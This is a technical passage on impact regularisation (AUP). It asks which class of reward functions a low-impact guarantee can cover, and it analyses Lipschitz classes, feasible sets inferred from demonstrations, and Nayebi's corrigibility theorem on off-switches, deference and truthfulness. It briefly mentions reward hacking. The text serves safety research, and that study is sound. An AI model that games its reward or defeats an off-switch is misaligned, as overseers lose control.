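| One egg cracked | 1 | 0.083 | 0.00001 | 0.005 |
| Cat gone | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| Everything burnt | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both distances rank the fire far above the egg. But one gives the cat the same value as an egg and the other gives it the price of a new cat, and most owners would reject both valuations of the cat.

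A reward can also change too abruptly for a class to include it. An owner whose recipe needs exactly twelve eggs loses all reward when one breaks. This reward is not linear, and under the replacement-cost distance it is in the Lipschitz class only if L is at least 100,000. At that L, with rewards still limited to the range from 0 to 1, all three changes in the table have a worst-case loss of 1. In any finite world, once L times the smallest distance between two states reaches 1, the Lipschitz class contains every reward function with values between 0 and 1, and the ban applies again.

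The designers can leave L open and report that, with the replacement-cost distance, losing the cat lowers the reward by at most 0.01 · L. Someone who thinks the cat matters 50 times as much as its price suggests can then set L = 50 and get a bound of 0.5.

Liu and colleagues give some experimental evidence on broad and narrow classes, although they study a policy's worst-case return rather than value loss. They trained one policy against every reward with a given correlation to the proxy, and another only against linear rewards over the proxy's features. The second policy did best against the worst of those linear rewards. They then tested both policies with the features of the true reward, some of which the proxy lacked. In a traffic simulation, for example, the true reward used commute time where the proxy used speed. The worst-case return of the policy trained on linear rewards fell, while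 the other policy's hardly changed.

In the broad class, the correlation does not constrain rewards in states that a chosen reference policy never visits, so the worst reward there can be arbitrarily bad. Liu and colleagues excluded trajectories that entered such states from the worst-case scores and reported the time spent in those states separately. They had no principled way to choose the correlation, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best expected worst-case return. The correlations they kept ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across their five environments.

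### Can designers specify a class at all?

Both early AUP papers avoid robust optimisation because it needs a feasible set of rewards, which designers may not be able to specify. In 2019, Turner and colleagues also distinguished AUP from a method that infers preferences from the initial state of the world, because that method assumes the correct reward is linear in known features. AUP does not require the correct reward to be among the auxiliary rewards or to belong to any specified class.

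*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lends the objection some support. It proves a lower bound on how much information designers need about the true reward to specify a safe one. The bound grows with the number of bits that identify a safe outcome times the number of safe outcomes a contingency plan has to list. For a coding agent, one outcome is a whole future record of prompts, data and logs, which might take terabytes to write down, and the plan might need to list millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, but the paper argues that generalising from one outcome to similar ones is unlikely to solve the problem.

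However, that bound is about a reward that an agent can safely maximise. An impact guarantee needs less, because the designers only want to keep the correct goal attainable until they can explain it. They may be able to name a class that contains the correct reward long before they can name the reward itself.

The other reply to the objection is that sampling also needs input from the designers. AUP's random rewards come from a distribution, and in 2022 Turner and colleagues conceded that the designers' uncertainty about the objective "is also hard to specify". Specifying a distribution also specifies a class, the rewards it can produce. In the gridworlds, this was the class of all rewards between 0 and 1. So the designers could specify a feasible set, but a guarantee for that set would have been the ban on irreversible actions. They could not specify a set that was small enough to be useful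 and still certain to contain the correct reward.

A distribution also assigns weights, and neutral weights are hard to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that drawing every reward independently and uniformly from −1 to 1 favours some policies over others, even though it seems uninformative. For example, suppose a robot can enter a left room with one permanent end state or a right room with two. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so going right is optimal for two thirds of random rewards.

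Lazzati and Metelli therefore construct distributions under which every deterministic policy is equally likely to be the one an expert demonstrates. In the example, the robot has two choices of room and two choices inside the right room. That makes four policies, and half of them go left. But if the designers give the robot a second button that also opens the left door, four of the six policies go left. A uniform distribution over policies depends on how the designers count actions, just as a uniform distribution over rewards depends on how they count states.

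A distribution does make it easy to grade harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a robot that knocks over a vase does worse than no robot at all, but the result is "hardly catastrophic". They measure harm on a scale from the expected value if nobody deploys the agent to the expected value of a simple trajectory unrelated to what people want, such as a random sequence of states. If these are 0.9 and 0.1, a robot that lowers the value to 0.89 has erased about 1% of the difference, and one that lowers it to 0.2 has erased about 88%.

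Both expectations use a probability distribution over the designer's reward. Marklund and colleagues interpret it as the designer's uncertainty, which exists even if the designer could write down the correct reward given enough time. The scale distinguishes a broken vase from a catastrophe, but because it is an average, it can still look acceptable when there is a total loss under an unlikely reward.

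### Learning the class from demonstrations

Designers can also use people's behaviour to narrow the class. Kim and colleagues collect demonstrations from several imperfect people and specify a limit ε for each person on how far their behaviour may fall short of optimal. The feasible reward set contains every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits. Each new demonstrator adds conditions, so the set can only shrink as demonstrators are added.

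Kim and colleagues use the set to learn good policies, but its definition also has a convenient consequence for impact guarantees. Suppose the world is deterministic, each state has a reward between 0 and 1, and a demonstrator reaches state s after t steps and takes action a there.

1. The demonstrator could have done nothing in s instead, and acted optimally afterwards. For any reward R, this would have raised the demonstrator's normalised value by at least γ^(t+1) · loss_R(s, a).
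2. If R is in the feasible set, no change of policy can raise that value by more than ε. The value loss of the action is therefore at most ε/γ^(t+1).

With ε = 0.02, γ = 0.99 and t = 10, the loss is at most about 0.022 for every reward in the set. So a cook who makes an omelette shows that cracking those eggs is acceptable. Since the cook never burns down the kitchen, the reward that gives 1 for an intact kitchen stays in the set, and the worst-case loss of a fire remains 1. The demonstrations distinguish cracking eggs from burning down the kitchen without anyone choosing features or a distance.

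The guarantee may still ban harmless actions that no demonstrator took. If all the demonstrators kept the floor free of scratches, perhaps by accident, the set includes a reward that depends entirely on the floor being unscratched. The set also includes constant rewards. Kim and colleagues have to deal with these because a constant reward gives no guidance on how to act, but constant rewards don't affect an impact guarantee, since no action causes a loss under them.

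The argument assumes, as Kim and colleagues state explicitly, that the declared limits do not exclude the true reward. Suppose a careless cook drops an egg that was worth 0.05 to the owner, but the designers have declared a limit of 0.02. The set then excludes the owner's actual reward, and the designers wrongly conclude that dropping the egg reduces the owner's reward by at most about 0.02. A looser limit would keep the owner's reward in the set but weaken the bound on every demonstrated action.

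Limited data can also exclude the true reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers experts whose policy is known only from a finite number of observed actions. It widens the set to include every reward that fits at least one policy within the margin of error. The wider set is less likely to miss the true reward, but its worst-case loss is at least as large.

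Demonstrations alone do not limit the size of rewards, so designers also have to choose a scale. Lazzati and Metelli note that without one, the worst-case shortfall of any policy would be infinite. Researchers have restricted rewards to the range from −1 to 1, but Lazzati and Metelli find it unclear what bias this introduces.

### If the true reward is outside the class

A guarantee still limits the loss when the true reward is slightly outside the class, because optimal values change gradually with the reward. If the guarantee limits the loss to ε for rewards in the class, and the true reward differs from some member of the class by at most δ in every state, then the true loss is at most ε + 2δ, by the same argument as for covers.

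For example, an owner's reward might be 0.7 times the undamaged share of the kitchen, plus 0.3 if the cat is at home. The linear class with eggs and kitchen as features contains the kitchen term, and adding a constant of 0.15 to that term changes no losses. The resulting reward differs from the owner's by 0.15 in every state. If the cat escapes, the loss over the class is zero, so the owner loses at most 2 × 0.15 = 0.3, which is exactly the actual loss.

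More generally, if the designers have left out something that adds between 0 and x to the reward, the bound rises by at most x. Designers who are confident that all their omissions together account for at most 5% of the score can add 0.05 to the bound and keep a useful guarantee. But it is hard to put an upper limit on how much things they have not thought of matter. Every reward between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the constant reward ½, so a δ of 0.5 gives a bound of at least 1, which rules nothing out.

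### What do recent proofs cover?

Many proofs about uncertain rewards assume the class is already specified. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to the field, notes that finding the worst reward for a fixed policy is efficient if, for instance, linear inequalities describe the class.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a regret bound for linear rewards with bounded weights. Each transition in the test has its own feature, so a linear function can represent any reward over transitions, but the class does not relate the rewards of different transitions. The true weights were drawn at random from a sphere inside the class, so the test checks the bound only for rewards inside the class, where its assumptions hold.

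The recent proof closest to AUP is in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi. In its basic version, an assistant can act, wait for a human's approval or switch itself off, and it can send the human a message. It maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, which reward deferring to the human, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, having a low impact and doing the task, in decreasing order of weight. The low-impact utility is minus the penalty

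(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ(S)] − E_b′[uᵢ(S)]|

where u₁, …, u_k are auxiliary utilities between 0 and 1, b is the assistant's current belief about the state S, and b′ is its predicted belief after its own move and the human's reply. The theorem says that under every optimal policy this penalty is zero. The proof replaces any message that leads to a penalty with a truthful one that leads to none, and it takes for granted that such a message exists.

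Nayebi proves that an assistant built with a given finite list of auxiliary utilities leaves their expected values unchanged. The proof works for any finite list, but the guarantee covers only the utilities on that list and their weighted sums. The expected values of other utilities may change.

The penalty can also miss lost options, as it did in the workshop, even for goals on the list, because it compares the current value of each utility rather than the best value still achievable. If one utility is "omelettes on the table" and the assistant locks the fridge and drops the only key down a drain, nobody can make an omelette any more. The penalty is still zero, because there were no omelettes on the table before or after.

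Designers could avoid this problem within the theorem by listing the normalised optimal values of k reward functions as the auxiliary utilities. A zero penalty would then mean that all k expected optimal values are unchanged. But this guarantee would cover only those k rewards, and their average could still lose value, as with "red" and "blue" in the workshop.

The list also cannot grow to cover an infinite class, because the proof needs a weight on low impact, relative to the task, that increases without limit as utilities are added. If a move is certain to change one of k yes-or-no utilities and leaves the others alone, the penalty is 1/k. The proof then requires the weight on low impact to be more than 2Bk times the weight on the task, where B is the largest absolute value of the task utility. With B = 1, this ratio must exceed 60 for 30 utilities and two million for a million utilities.

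A second theorem extends the result to many rounds and to utilities that the assistant has learned imperfectly. It bounds the probability that the assistant ever acts without approval, lies or incurs a low-impact penalty, again for the listed utilities only. Its conditions are very restrictive and can hold only if the discount factor γ is below 1/9, where a reward two steps away counts for little more than 1% of an immediate one. This limit follows because the theorem requires a safety margin for low impact to exceed 2B_max · γ/(1−γ), where B_max is the sum of the five weights with the task weight multiplied by B. The margin cannot exceed the weight on low impact, which is less than B_max/4 because three other weights are larger. Nayebi suggests clipping rewards to allow larger discount factors, but the theorem as stated does not cover the values of 0.97 and 0.996 that the AUP experiments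 used.
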